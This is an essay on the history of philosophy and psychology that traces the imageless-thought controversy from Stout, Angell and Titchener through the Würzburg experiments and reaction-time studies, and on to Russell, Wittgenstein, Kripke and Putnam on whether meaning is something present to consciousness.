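Much of the quarrel was a misunderstanding. Angell had taken Stout to mean that some moments of thought contain no imagery or sensation. Stout replied that he was speaking of one constituent of a person's total state, which also contains a sensation or image. He was not certain that a sign must always be present, but he did not wish to argue the point. If people ever grasp a meaning without a sign, he said, this "plays no important part in our mental life".

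When Stout read, he both saw the word and articulated it inwardly, and he maintained that he usually needed no other imagery. So he defended only the weaker version of imageless thought, which allows images of words.

Angell, in *Imageless Thought* (1911), traced the confusion to the word "mode". Stout had used "mode of consciousness" to mean an aspect of a state, but Angell had read it as a separate kind of state. Angell complained that advocates of imageless thought kept citing Stout for a doctrine Stout had disowned, and he quoted Stout's *Manual* against them. It says that an idea can no more exist without an image than perception can without sensation, but that the image is only one constituent of the idea, and the other, the meaning, is more important.

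Some disagreement remained after the misunderstanding was cleared up. Stout rejected two accounts of how a word such as "horse" can mean horses to someone. One is that it makes her recall an image of a horse. The other is that, when she recalls no image, the word merely stands in for one. He argued against both from Angell's own descriptions, in which a tingling sense of meaning comes first and definite images follow at the end of the sentence. In that case, Stout pointed out, the sense of meaning cannot be made of those images.

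That is a fair point about the images that arrive late, but it does not apply to the inner sounds and muscular strains, which Angell said he noticed while the sentence was still in progress. He could have replied that the tingling sense was made of these.

Stout's other argument concerned a word that fades without calling up any clear image. Angell had said that a person then often feels a "placid conviction" that she could summon the associations that give the word its meaning. Stout asked how she could be confident about associations she was not yet at all aware of. This argument is less persuasive, because people are often confident that they could sing the second verse of a song before any of it has come to mind, and that confidence may come only from having done it before.

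Stout and Angell also reported different experiences. Stout said that he usually had no imagery at the end of a sentence or paragraph, and that he had read Angell's article and dictated his answer with hardly any. He named Victor Egger as one of many competent observers who agreed with him, but conceded that the German scholar Heymann Steinthal came closer to Angell. He did not accuse Angell of observing badly. He thought the difference mattered little, since even Angell had found that the sense of meaning came before the images.

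By 1911 Angell had granted the main point, that understanding has an aspect distinct from sensation and image. He doubted that any psychologist of repute would deny it, but Titchener did.

### Hoernlé on what stands at the centre

Stout had called meaning the more important part of an idea, though that does not make it the more prominent part. Hoernlé claimed that meaning is also normally what a person is most aware of.

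According to Angell's 1911 paper, Hoernlé accepted that sensations and images are present in ordinary thinking. He held that a sign and its meaning are inseparable, and that the sign, which normally consists of sensory elements, is normally subordinate to the meaning. In his view, people distinguish the two only when they reflect; they do not first experience them separately and then connect them.

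When someone reads a friend's letter for the news, for example, her attention is on the friend's new job and move to another town. She has to see the ink to read the news, but she is not aware of the marks, the news and a link between them as separate things. If she then rereads the letter to count the spelling mistakes, she notices the words as rows of letters and may finish a paragraph without having followed it. She has now separated the sign from the meaning, but it would be a mistake to suppose that they were already separate when she first read the letter.

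According to Angell, Hoernlé used this view to criticize James, who had put the image or sensation at the focus of consciousness and ordinarily left the meaning to the fringe. Angell understood Hoernlé to allow that either can occupy the focus, but to think that the meaning usually does. The two philosophers therefore explain failed introspection differently. James thought the meaning is faint and fleeting and disappears when someone tries to hold it still, while Hoernlé thought it is the most prominent thing in the reader's mind until she inspects her experience and so brings forward the sign.

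The sentence that Angell quoted also suggests why psychologists concentrate on the sensory part. Hoernlé conceded that every such whole contains sensory elements and apparently cannot be present without them, but he denied that this entitles anyone to treat them as "the only solid and substantial factor". The fact that meaning never occurs without sensory elements does not show that only sensory elements occur.

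This explains how a psychologist might misinterpret what he finds, but not why a careful observer would find only sensory elements. A distinction in the *Groundwork* may help. Stout wrote there that when he listens to a bell, the listening is his own activity, while the sensation of sound is an object for him, which he can attend to, compare with other sounds, and judge for loudness and duration. If understanding is an activity like listening, an observer describing her experience will naturally describe the sound, because it has qualities she can name. Stout did not draw this conclusion about reports of meaning in that passage, but it agrees with what he told Angell about understanding and the word.

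### Angell's two objections

Angell called Hoernlé's analysis admirable but doubted that the facts were as obvious as Hoernlé made them seem. He thought it at least plausible that meaning and image come and go together. Suppose a cook follows a recipe while a newsreader talks on the radio. The words of the recipe and their meaning are both at the focus of consciousness, and the newsreader's words and their general meaning are both at the margin. Someone who says that meaning is focal and imagery marginal is comparing the meaning of the recipe with the newsreader's words, and someone who says the opposite is comparing the words of the recipe with the meaning of the news. If Angell was right, James and Hoernlé could each keep finding examples without settling the question.

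The letter seems to count against Angell, since there the words become prominent while their own meaning fades. But he could answer that a reader hunting for mistakes has found a new meaning for the marks, as correct or incorrect spellings, and that this meaning is at the focus together with them. This answer is consistent, but it broadens "meaning" to cover anything that a person takes a thing to be, which makes it hard to imagine how a sign could ever be prominent without a meaning. Hoernlé might be happy with that, since he said that the two are inseparable, but he would then have to explain how one can regularly be more prominent than the other.

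Angell's other objection was that Hoernlé seemed to move between the logical meaning of a word and a person's consciousness of its meaning. "Grandmother" means the mother of a parent, whoever uses the word, but a man who says that he is visiting his grandmother on Sunday may not be thinking of his parents at all. Similarly, even if the whole point of a word is to convey a meaning, and sounds matter only because they help to do this, it doesn't follow that the meaning is what the speaker is most aware of.

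Angell presented this as a suspicion and did not identify a passage in which Hoernlé made the mistake. But the risk is real, and it affects the most natural evidence for Hoernlé's view, that newspaper readers remember the story and forget the wording. We cannot infer from this what was at the centre of their attention as they read, because the wording may have been prominent at the time and faded sooner.

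### Describing the word that one has understood

Neither objection undermines Stout and Hoernlé's more modest claim that understanding is a conscious part of the experience and the sign is another part. If they were right, a person may understand a word completely and yet describe only its sign when asked to inspect the experience.

The reader who was stopped at "bank" may report only the inner sound, and her report may be accurate even though she understood the word as well as anyone does. When she adds that she took it to mean the side of the river, she is also correct, but she has only supplied more words with the same meaning and has not described what it was like to understand "bank".

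Giving the reader more time to introspect would not settle the matter. Angell said that images crowd in as soon as a reader stops to reflect, and he took this as a sign that images had been involved all along. Stout could accept the observation and say that the images grew out of a meaning she had already grasped without them. Both would expect her to report images after a pause, so such a report would not favor either view. If she still reports only the sound of the word, Stout and Hoernlé can explain that too, but so can Titchener, who thought that she had left nothing out.

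## Titchener and the Würzburg psychologists: what trained observers found

Titchener accepted that people understand words but denied that their understanding is a separate ingredient of experience, beyond sounds, pictures and bodily feelings. Reviewers of his previous book complained that he had assumed this and ignored the latest experiments on thinking. In *Lectures on the Experimental Psychology of the Thought-Processes*, Titchener (1909) conceded that the complaint was essentially fair but tried to show that his view was correct.

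Titchener's case depends on the claim that a very slight image can serve as a meaning. When he read about a stately heroine stepping out on to a lawn, he saw a tall figure whose only clear part was a hand holding up a steel-grey skirt. For him, that detail was the meaning of "stately". An observer who looked for a full picture of a lady on a lawn might find none, and conclude too quickly that she had understood the sentence without an image.

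Bodily feelings are even easier to overlook. Titchener noticed that he sat down at his typewriter differently to write a lecture, answer business letters or write to a close friend. The pressures inside his body, the tension in his back and legs, his facial expression and his breathing all changed, and he thought instruments could record many of these differences. A less practised observer might miss these feelings and report only that she knew what kind of letter she was about to write.

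Everyone in the dispute agreed that sensations and images exist. Many states that seem to lack them turn out to contain some on closer inspection, so Titchener could fairly ask anyone who proposed a new ingredient to show that it would not disappear on closer inspection too. He had searched his own states of doubt, hesitation, belief and trying to remember, and had found only sensations and images. He admitted that the search was rough and uncontrolled. It gives a reason to withhold belief in a further ingredient, which is weaker than evidence that there is none.

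### Meaning as context

Titchener held that the meaning of a sensation or image is its context, by which he meant the further sensations or images that a person's situation adds to it. A reader who comes to "bank" after reading about a boat hears the word inwardly and also pictures a slope, or has a slight feeling of leaning forward to climb. After a sentence about a cheque, the same sound might bring a picture of a counter. On Titchener's theory, these additions are what "bank" means to her, as far as consciousness goes.

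An obvious objection is that when two images occur side by side, neither is the meaning of the other. Titchener replied that they can make a meaning in the right circumstances. He supposed that animals originally responded to each kind of situation with a bodily posture, and that the feel of the posture gave meaning to whatever the animal was attending to. Images and words later took over much of this role. Words were especially suitable because they had begun as gestures, so a word could be both the thing understood and part of its own context.

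This doesn't fully answer the objection. A picture of a muddy slope could accompany "mud", "steep" or "river" as easily as "bank", and nothing in the picture determines which of its features matter. If the reader's situation and habits determine this, they are not part of the picture. Titchener's Cornell colleague Weld accepted something close to this in *Meaning and Process as Distinguished by the Reaction Method* (1917). He wrote that it was never part of the theory that the accompanying image even represents what the word signifies. The theory concerns what an observer can find in her mind when a word means something to her, so she could describe the whole context accurately and still not have said what the word means.

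Titchener also doubted that meaning has to be conscious. He thought that habits of the brain could carry it with nothing in mind to represent it, as when a person skims pages quickly, plays a piece of music in a particular key, or changes languages as she turns from one neighbour to another at dinner. When he had to recognize shades of grey in one set of experiments, the recognition sometimes consisted of a quiver in the stomach. At other times he recognized a grey and found nothing in his consciousness except the grey.

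Titchener agreed that a familiar word feels different from a nonsense word, but he thought the difference was an extra feeling that came with the nonsense word. Mangan later concluded the opposite from the way a repeated word turns into noise. He took this to show that the familiar word had carried a feeling until repetition removed it. Both accounts fit the change in experience. Titchener offered his tentatively and asked others to confirm it.

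The concession makes his theory more believable, since fluent readers don't picture everything they read. It also makes the theory hard to refute by introspection, because Titchener can call any image an observer finds the context and attribute the lack of one to habit. The one remaining prediction is that images should fade as a person becomes practised, and Titchener wanted experimenters to trace this within a single mind.

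### The feeling of "but"

James had claimed that there is a feeling of "but" that nobody can hold still. Titchener examined his own and found a picture. He had once sat on a platform behind an emphatic lecturer who often said "but". Ever since, his feeling of "but" had included a bald head with a fringe of hair below it and a massive black shoulder, moving quickly across his view from upper left to lower right. He also had a bodily sense of acting the word out, and he thought that his feelings of "if", "why" and "therefore" normally took this bodily form.

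Titchener can't have needed the picture to understand "but", because he understood the word long before he heard that lecturer. The bodily feeling is a better candidate for what he needed. The psychologist Margaret Washburn had suggested that this feeling began as the baffled state of a primitive animal when two things prompted incompatible movements at once, and she believed that people could no longer analyse it. Titchener answered that an organism "need not be more primitive than a professor of psychology" to feel the suspended movement.

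He also reported that a connecting word often turned his thoughts in a new direction though he could find nothing that represented the relation. He compared the word to the button on a barrel organ that changes the tune. So he reported understanding such words sometimes with a picture, sometimes with a bodily feeling and sometimes with neither. This is a difficulty for the view that understanding "but" requires one particular conscious feeling. James, however, would say that when Titchener found nothing, the feeling had passed before he could catch it.

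### Three kinds of task

The Würzburg psychologists hoped to do better by giving observers something definite to think about and questioning them immediately after. Titchener disagreed with many of their conclusions but described their procedures in detail.

In 1901 Karl Marbe wanted to know what turns an experience into a judgement, meaning something that can be right or wrong. He gave his observers two objects of the same size and shape but different weights. They lifted each in turn, turned the heavier one upside down, and reported everything they had experienced. In other trials they sang back the note of a tuning fork, added numbers or answered factual questions. The observers were astonished to find no experience that marked their judgements as judgements.

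The observers did mention states that they could not break down into images. Some were doubts and certainties, while others were more specific, such as the realization that a division would leave no remainder. In a related study published the same year, August Mayer and Johannes Orth asked people to respond to one word with another. When Orth heard "mustard", he noticed something peculiar that he could describe only as the suggestion of a familiar phrase, and then the word "grain" came to him. The investigators called such states conscious attitudes.

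Marbe's negative result is less surprising than it sounds, because many of his tasks were easy. In one, he pointed to an object on the table and asked Oswald Külpe, who headed the Würzburg laboratory, what it was. Külpe said "An ink bottle" and reported that the answer had come quite automatically. Titchener found this faintly comic and doubted that the answer had involved any judgement.

In a study that appeared in 1904, Henry Watt told his observers how their reply had to be related to a printed noun, then showed them the noun. In one series they had to name a wider class, such as "animal" for "dog", and in another they had to name a part. A chronoscope measured how long they took. Because a whole episode is a lot to remember, Watt also ran trials in which they observed only one stage closely: the preparation, the appearance of the word, the search for a reply or its arrival.

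At the start of a series, observers repeated the task to themselves two or three times. After a few trials they said it once, and then not at all, but the task still guided their replies. In similar work, Narziss Ach showed observers a card with the figures 6 and 2 separated by a line. They answered 8, 4 or 3 depending on whether they had agreed to add, subtract or divide, although they seldom had the instruction in mind when the card appeared.

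Titchener acknowledged that this was a real discovery. He thought it ruled out explaining thinking by listing the contents of consciousness. The finding doesn't depend much on trusting the observers, because anyone can check that the instruction to subtract produces 4, whatever the person subtracting believes about her mind.

Karl Bühler used much harder material. In experiments published in 1907, he read out aphorisms or asked questions that needed thought but could be answered with yes or no, timed the reply with a stopwatch, and then asked for a full description. He had seven observers but relied entirely on the two most experienced, Külpe and Ernst Dürr. One question was "Can our thought apprehend the nature of thought?" The observer listed as K., presumably Külpe, answered yes after six seconds. He reported that the question had struck him as comical and that he suspected a trick. Then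 Hegel's objection to Kant occurred to him, and he knew exactly what it was about without any words or images. The name "Hegel" came up in inner speech only afterwards.

Bühler concluded that thoughts are a basic kind of experience. He said they can be more or less clear and more or less assured, but it makes no sense to ask how intense they are or which sensory qualities they contain. Stout and Hoernlé held that a meaning normally comes together with some sign, but K. reported thinking of Hegel's objection without noticing any sign for it until the name appeared.

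In later experiments Bühler tested memory for thoughts. Observers heard a list of sayings, then had to match each saying in a second list with one of similar meaning from the first. For example, "When the calf is stolen, the farmer mends the cow-house" went with a saying about people who check the cask once the wine is running into the cellar. Success would show that people can find a sentence by its meaning when the words and the scene are quite different, but not whether the meaning was conscious while they searched.

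### Describing a thought and saying what it is about

Wilhelm Wundt, the leading experimental psychologist in Germany, called Bühler's experiments counterfeit. In his view, one person questioning another in a laboratory was not an experiment, and nothing in the procedure distinguished its introspections from casual everyday ones. According to Angell, Wundt blamed the reports of imageless thought on bad observation and a false assumption. Wundt had long held that experiments fail with the higher kinds of thinking, which psychologists should study through language, myth and custom.

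Titchener did not accept all of this, but he agreed that Bühler's method kept experimenters from varying conditions systematically. An experimenter can make a tone slightly louder and see whether the report changes, but nobody knew how to alter a question so that K.'s thought about Hegel would change slightly.

Titchener's main charge was that the observers were describing the wrong thing. Students new to his laboratory often committed what he called the stimulus error, describing the thing in front of them instead of the sensation. When asked to compare the loudness of two noises made by falling balls, they compared the heights from which they imagined the balls had dropped, and when asked to compare greys, they compared pieces of grey paper.

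Titchener thought that Bühler's observers had made a similar mistake. One of them considered the claim that to give every man his own is to will justice and achieve chaos. The observer reported a peculiar stage of reflection and a tendency to agree, and then the thought of Herbert Spencer's criticism of altruism, with no image except the word "Spencer". Titchener held that only the mention of this inner word described the experience, and that the part about altruism stated what the observer had been thinking about.

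Ernst von Aster made much the same criticism, and so did Dürr, who had supplied half of Bühler's best evidence. Dürr recalled that during the sessions he had often felt he was simply putting his thoughts into words. If that counted as psychological description, he said, anyone who exchanged thoughts with a friend would be giving introspective reports. This testimony is damaging because Dürr was one of Bühler's own observers, but it shows only that he had failed to describe his thoughts. A better description might still not have mentioned images.

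A more serious problem is that Titchener's rule may keep meaning out of reports by definition. If the reader who was stopped at "bank" follows the rule, she is allowed to report the inner sound, the picture and the slight lean forward. She is not allowed to say that she took the word to mean the side of the river, because that is what her thought was about. Even if she was also aware of the meaning itself, she could not tell Titchener which meaning it was without breaking the rule, because people identify a meaning by saying what is meant.

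The rule leaves room for imageless thought. Titchener said his side must either complete its analysis or openly admit failure, and he was willing to count as basic any process that resisted analysis throughout a person's experience. An observer could therefore report something non-sensory by describing its other features, as Bühler did when he mentioned clearness and assurance. But the rule excludes the specific meaning of a word. If two people take "bank" differently but their sounds, pictures and postures match, their permitted reports will match too. A laboratory that follows the rule therefore can't treat the absence of meanings from its reports as evidence that its observers were unaware of them.

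August Messer, another of the Würzburg group, had compared the psychologist who lists only sensations and images to someone who tries to understand money by examining what it is made of. Titchener replied that if thought refers to an object by its nature, the reference should be there whatever task the observer has. If the reference comes from the task, as Messer seemed to say, then observers could drop the task and study thoughts as they study sensations. This is a good reply to Messer, but it doesn't refute someone who holds that thought refers to an object by its nature.

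Both sides also had reason to worry that instructions were producing the results. Messer told his observers to count as a judgement only what could be fully expressed in a statement with a subject and a predicate, and they reported that a relation between subject and predicate was essential to judging. Titchener remarked that Messer had taken out of the experiments pretty much what he put in. At Cornell, William Bagley found that analysis could reduce everything in his observers' reports on spoken sentences to sensation or feeling. Titchener admitted that these observers might have been predisposed to find this.

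### Woodworth's thought of diamonds

The American psychologist Robert Woodworth went further than Stout, claiming that people have moments of clear thought with no sensation or image, not even of a word. Like Bühler, he asked people questions and then asked how the answer had come to them. One person, asked what substances cost more than gold, said "Diamonds". This person had no picture of a diamond in mind, and reported that "the thought of diamonds was there before the sound of the word".

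In 1906 Woodworth wrote that a meaning can call up an image just as well as an image can call up a meaning, and that the two differ in quality as red differs from cold. He believed thinking probably always starts from meanings, and that some people also get pictures because their senses are more excitable. He rejected explanations of his cases as unconscious processes because he counted them among the clearest moments of consciousness. He also noted that only a small part of the brain's cortex is sensory, and suggested that the rest might support experiences of another kind.

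Angell replied that most of the remaining cortex connects the sensory regions with one another and with the regions that control movement, so its activity would normally depend on the senses. He gave such speculation little weight on either side. His main complaint was that Woodworth described imageless thoughts almost entirely in negative terms, as not visual, auditory or tactile. What was left reminded Angell of the Cheshire cat's smile.

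The joke has some force, but the demand behind it is partly unfair. Woodworth could say that the thought was of diamonds, which is a positive and specific description, but Titchener's rule forbids it. Titchener asked what a "thought-of" is and said that Woodworth's observers had indicated their experience without describing it.

The diamond example has a simpler weakness. The question had already put words about gold and cost into the person's mind. Angell had criticized Woodworth's experiments on voluntary movement on similar grounds, because a spoken instruction can prepare someone to act even if they then stop noticing it. A report that no image came just before "diamonds" doesn't show what mental processes the question had already started.

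### Putting a clock on meaning

T. V. Moore tried to settle the matter with reaction times. In a 1915 study he showed people familiar words such as "tree", "shears" and "fork". They responded in some trials as soon as they understood the word, and in others only once they had a visual image of the object. Moore reasoned that if the meaning is the image, or comes from it, the image should take no longer to appear than the meaning. He made similar comparisons between a sense of an object's purpose and imagery of using it, and between the meaning of a drawing and its name. The responses to meaning were almost always faster, so he rejected Titchener's theory.

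Weld repeated the comparison with 29 words that his observers did not know, such as "burin", "hippogriff" and "peruke", because under the context theory familiar words may have lost their images through habit. He taught the meanings with pen-and-ink drawings. Before each word, he told the observer whether to respond to the meaning or to an image. The observer responded with a lip key, and a chronoscope timed the response in thousandths of a second.

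His first two observers, both graduate students, gave opposite results over more than 150 trials of each kind. F. L. Dimmick took on average 1,381 milliseconds to respond to an image and 1,482 to respond to a meaning. J. G. Rich took 670 for an image and 583 for a meaning. Rich's result agrees with Moore's.

When Weld asked the observers what they had been doing, he found that they had understood the instructions differently. Dimmick eventually decided that the meaning was the connection between the word and the image, so he waited until he had both. Rich responded as soon as he knew anything about the word. Given "peruke," he might think of the word "wig" before any picture came to him. When told to respond to an image, Rich responded as soon as one began to form, even if it was the wrong one, whereas Dimmick usually made sure it was of the right object.

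Weld argued that Moore had overlooked this. Moore had asked for a visual image of the object that the word named, so his observers had to take the image as a picture of that object, which is already a response to a meaning. The observers also differed about what counted as understanding. Some reported only that they knew the word, while Külpe, on seeing "violet", reported general knowledge of a particular kind of flower. On Weld's view, Moore had timed various meanings against one another and never a bare image.

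Weld's criticism is fair, but it doesn't make Moore's result worthless. If people know what "tree" means before they picture a tree, their understanding can't consist of the picture. Titchener could accept that, because a word, a twinge in the muscles or a habit might have carried the meaning first. Rich's reports do fit the idea that images fade with practice. Early on, his meanings came with pictures. Later they came more often with words or feelings of movement, and towards the end he sometimes could not say how they had come. Stout could explain these reports just as easily by saying that the meaning had been distinct from the picture all along.

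Weld then tried to match each kind of meaning with its own sensation in a third observer, the psychologist W. S. Foster. Foster took an average of 540 milliseconds to respond to a sense that the word was familiar, and 559 to respond to the bodily "glow" that went with it. He took 602 to respond to feeling sure that he could work out the meaning, and 684 to respond to the relaxation around his eyes that accompanied this. But he took 726 to respond to grasping the meaning, and only 617 to respond to the picture or feeling of movement that went with it. Each average came from nine or ten trials.

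Weld suggested that people may be more used to responding to meanings, which would shorten those times even if meaning and sensation arrived together, or that the times might be the same within the limits of variation. He explained the reversed order in the last pair by supposing that an image can trigger a response while it is still forming, whereas a meaning comes only once the image is more definite. Each suggestion is reasonable by itself, but together they make the context theory compatible with meanings that arrive before, with or after their images.

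The clock gave an independent measure of the time that passed before the key moved, but only the observer could say what had prompted the movement. If Rich and Dimmick had not described their methods, Weld would have had two sets of precise numbers that contradicted each other. He could use their descriptions to explain the difference, but only by trusting the kind of report that the timing was meant to check.

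### Angell on why nobody could win

By 1911 Angell thought the dispute had sunk to "It is!" and "It isn't!" He considered three explanations for the disagreement. The observers might have different kinds of minds, some might be poor observers, or they might be using the same name for different things.

Titchener found it hard to believe that some people have a basic ingredient of thought that others wholly lack. People differ in how much imagery they have, but he thought a difference of this kind would be like a race with six fingers on each hand. The comparison persuades only someone who already regards imageless thought as an additional part of the mind. If Stout was right that everyone grasps meanings, people might differ only in how often they notice themselves doing so without also noticing a mental image.

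Angell thought much of the quarrel came from misunderstanding. Some people who denied having images were thinking only of pictures and forgot about inner speech or the faint movements of speaking, and others overlooked bodily posture. Some people in his own laboratory relied heavily on the sound of the pen to control their handwriting, though they would ordinarily have dismissed it as an annoyance. But Woodworth and Bühler knew about these possibilities and rejected them for their own cases, so Angell concluded that they had probably observed badly. He called this conclusion the lesser of two evils, and granted that the number of trained people who agreed with them had become suspiciously large for that explanation.

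Nobody had a way to test that conclusion. A psychologist can check how well someone judges weights by using a scale. For imageless thought, the only sign of a good observer was that she gave the right reports, and the two sides disagreed about which reports were right. Training couldn't settle the disagreement, because each laboratory trained people in its own idea of what a description should contain. Even perfect agreement within a laboratory might have come from its instructions. Researchers who now interrupt people at random moments to ask about their experience face the same difficulty.

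This doesn't justify dismissing every report from Würzburg. Watt's observers said they had stopped thinking about the task, but their replies showed that it was still guiding them. It took both the reports and the replies to show that the task could guide them without their thinking about it. K.'s statement that he had known what Hegel's objection was about, without words or images, may have been just as accurate. But he would have behaved the same way if the name "Hegel" had passed faintly through his mind a moment earlier and he had missed it.

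The work on tasks lasted better than the dispute about images. Humphrey (1951), in *Thinking*, called the Würzburg research the most massive and acute experimental attack on the problem of thought, though he found its vocabulary out of date. He saw the set task as a forerunner of what psychologists of his own time studied as motive. But he wrote that once psychologists consider a thinking person together with her surroundings, the problem of meaning largely breaks down into others that experimenters already know how to study, and no separate psychological problem is left.

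## The view that meaning is not something present to consciousness

Titchener allowed that a habit of the brain can carry a word's meaning with nothing in consciousness to represent it. In lectures published in 1921, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell treated habit as the ordinary way that words carry meaning. He held that a person understands a word if suitable circumstances make her use it and hearing it makes her behave suitably, and he remarked that dogs often meet the second condition.

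### Habits that nobody can see by looking inward

Russell imagined crossing a London street with an absent-minded friend and saying, "Look out, there's a motor coming," at which the friend glances round and jumps aside. Russell thought that no idea need come between hearing the words and jumping, because the friend shows that he understands by doing the right thing. A Frenchman who knew a little English might translate the sentence to himself first, and a child who did not know "motor" would need someone to point to the car. Different things go through their minds, but all of them can come to understand the word.

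Russell concluded that a word is related to its meaning by a kind of causal law, which governs when people use the word and what they do when they hear it. Through past experience, the word comes to have some, but not all, of the same effects as the thing it means. For example, hearing "motor" can make someone leap aside, as a car would.

If this is right, introspection cannot reveal what words mean. However closely someone listens to "motor" in her head, she will hear a sound but not what that sound regularly makes her do. Russell compared understanding language to understanding cricket, and thought that a person who uses a word correctly need not be able to say what it means, just as a planet need not know Kepler's laws.

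Russell's comparison of a speaker to a planet is poor in one respect, since most people who use "bank" can explain the word when asked. He could answer that explaining a word is another habit, which people usually learn along with the habits of using it. He would then have to explain why people's explanations agree so well with their use.

Russell did not dispense with images either. When the child later tells someone about the car, no car is there and nobody jumps. Russell thought that the child is then describing a remembered picture and that the listener forms a similar one. He wrote that without at least the possibility of such pictures, the words are mere counters. He added that this might be an overstatement, because words gradually come to produce directly the effects that images once had. Titchener similarly expected images to fade with practice.

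The street example has a further difficulty: "There's no motor coming" also contains the word "motor", but it makes nobody jump. A word's effect on a hearer depends on the rest of the sentence, so a causal law for "motor" would have to cover every sentence in which the word could appear, and Russell did not state such a law.

### Whom two people were thinking of

Wittgenstein also looked to the use of words rather than their inner accompaniments, but he did not offer a causal theory. In *Philosophical Investigations*, he wrote that people say the meaning matters and not the word, and then imagine the meaning as a second thing beside the word, as a cow is a separate thing from the money that buys it. He suggested comparing meaning instead to what one can do with money.

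Wittgenstein thought that if God had looked into our minds, he could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. Suppose someone in an office says, "He's late again," and two colleagues later agree that they both thought of Martin. Wittgenstein considered a similar case and asked whether it would be enough if each had silently said the same words. He answered that the words would be only a germ, which needs a language and a context before it can express a thought about that man. Even if each colleague said "Martin" inwardly and pictured a thin man with a beard, that would not settle whom they meant, because there are many Martins and this one might have a twin with the same beard.

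The remark is striking because God would presumably miss nothing. Wittgenstein thinks the connection with Martin lies in the colleagues' circumstances and in what they would say, not in what happens in their minds as they speak. They work with him, the empty chair is his, and they would give his name if anyone asked. An opponent might say that God would also see their memories and everything they were ready to say. But then "mind" includes a person's history and abilities, which are not events that accompany the word, and Wittgenstein could agree.

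He also claimed that no process accompanying a word could have the consequences of meaning something. He compared this with the difference between a calculation and an experiment. A surprising result in an experiment is still the result, but someone who multiplies 12 by 12 and gets 143 has made a mistake. Similarly, if the speaker meant Martin, she said something false if Martin arrived on time, and she ought to correct a listener who goes to look for Mark. Picturing a beard does not commit her to any of this.

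The argument is strong against Titchener, who thought the conscious part of meaning consisted of such pictures and bodily feelings. It is less decisive against Stout, who held that understanding is a consciousness of Martin from the start and needs nothing else to connect it with Martin. Wittgenstein could ask how a momentary state can settle which corrections the speaker must later accept. Stout would probably have to appeal to the dispositions left by her past experience, and those are not conscious.

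Wittgenstein also explains the failure of introspection differently from James. James believed that the feeling of meaning is present but escapes introspection. Wittgenstein thought that attention could discover only what is going on in a person now, and that this is the wrong place to look. Someone who wants to observe how the right word comes to her must wait for the next occasion or act the scene out, and if she acts it out she will find mainly gestures, facial expressions and tones of voice.

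Wittgenstein applied this to James's forgotten name. In his view, "It's on the tip of my tongue" does not describe an experience, though experiences may surround it. A speaker uses it to tell a listener that the word has escaped her and that she hopes to find it soon. He argued that if people never did find the word, the phrase would hardly have its present use, however vivid the feeling. Stephens (2001), in *The Philosophical Psychology of William James and Ludwig Wittgenstein*, argues that Wittgenstein significantly misread James on several issues, so James's own view may be closer to Wittgenstein's than these criticisms suggest.

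Wittgenstein accepted that people sometimes feel a difference between two uses of a word, as with "march", but he did not think this feeling matters as meaning does. A court may need to know how someone meant a word, and can infer it from the facts of the case. He doubted that how she experienced the word could matter in the same way.

### Sixty-eight plus fifty-seven

In a 1982 book, the American philosopher Saul Kripke turned some of Wittgenstein's remarks into a puzzle about arithmetic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he presented it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and whether he read Wittgenstein accurately is a separate question.

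Suppose a woman has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, introduces at this point a "bizarre" sceptic, who asks how the woman knows that she used to mean plus by "+" and did not mean quus. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, gives the definition:

x quus y = x + y, if both x and y are less than 57; otherwise 5.

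So 20 quus 30 is 50, just as 20 plus 30 is, but 68 quus 57 is 5. If the woman meant quus all along, she should now answer 5 to be consistent with her past use of the sign.

The sceptic asks which of the two functions the woman's sign stood for, and every sum she has ever done fits both. He accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125. But she never told herself what to answer for this sum, and as Kripke observed, she had given herself only a finite number of examples.

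She may search her memory for something better. Perhaps she always pictured pushing two heaps of marbles together, but the heaps were always small, and for small heaps the picture fits quus equally well. Perhaps she remembers a teacher telling her to count everything in both heaps. The sceptic can then ask what she meant by "count", since she has never followed that instruction with 125 marbles. She may also remember a feeling of certainty, or a special feeling that came with the plus sign. Someone who meant quus could have had the same feeling, and a feeling does not contain the answer to a sum. Even if the sceptic grants her a perfect memory of every image and sensation she ever had, the puzzle is no easier.

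A follower of Russell would say that her habits settle what she meant, because she was already disposed to say 125. But people also have habits of error. If habits alone fixed what she meant, a pupil who regularly forgot to carry the one would be correctly calculating some odd function of her own rather than adding incorrectly. The sceptic asked what she ought to answer, and we can't learn that from her habits, which only let us predict what she will answer.

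Kripke's sceptic concludes that there was no fact about what a speaker meant. Kripke's own "sceptical solution" accepts that no such fact exists and looks instead at when other people count someone as adding. Few philosophers liked this solution. Martin Kusch, who defends Kripke and thinks that none of the main objections is decisive, writes that no other recent book in English-language philosophy has attracted as much criticism and so few supporters.

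Someone who does not go nearly as far as Kripke can still accept that remembered images and feelings do not determine whether a person meant plus or quus. Stout's defenders could say that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state of mind, which we should not expect to be made up of images. That may be true, but it does not explain how a person's state of mind at one time could determine the right answer to sums she had never considered.

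### Water on Twin Earth

The sceptic's question concerns one person and her own past, whereas Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, compared two people who are alike inwardly. He imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, almost exactly like ours. Its rivers and lakes contain a liquid that tastes and quenches thirst like water but has a long, complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ. People there speak English and call the liquid "water".

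Putnam then set the case in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry of water. Oscar lives on Earth, and his duplicate on Twin Earth has the same feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. Each uses "water" to refer to the liquid around him, so Oscar refers to H2O and his duplicate refers to XYZ, although their scientists would need about fifty years to find this out.

Putnam had to explain why the reference already differed in 1750. He argued that when someone points to a glass and says "This is called water", she intends the word to apply to whatever is the same liquid as most of what her community calls water. Chemists may take a long time to discover what counts as the same liquid. An Earth sailor who landed on Twin Earth in 1750 and called the sea "water" would have been mistaken, even though nobody could yet have corrected him.

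Putnam also gave an example without science fiction. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and he said his concept of one was exactly the same as his concept of the other. Yet when he said "elm" he referred to elms, as everyone else does. He concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head." However carefully he examined his concept, he would not have found out which tree he was talking about.

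One objection to Putnam's Twin Earth argument is that human bodies are largely water, so the second Oscar could not be an exact duplicate of the first. This does little to weaken the argument, because Putnam gave a parallel example in which pots and pans are aluminium on Earth and molybdenum on Twin Earth, and only a metallurgist could tell the difference.

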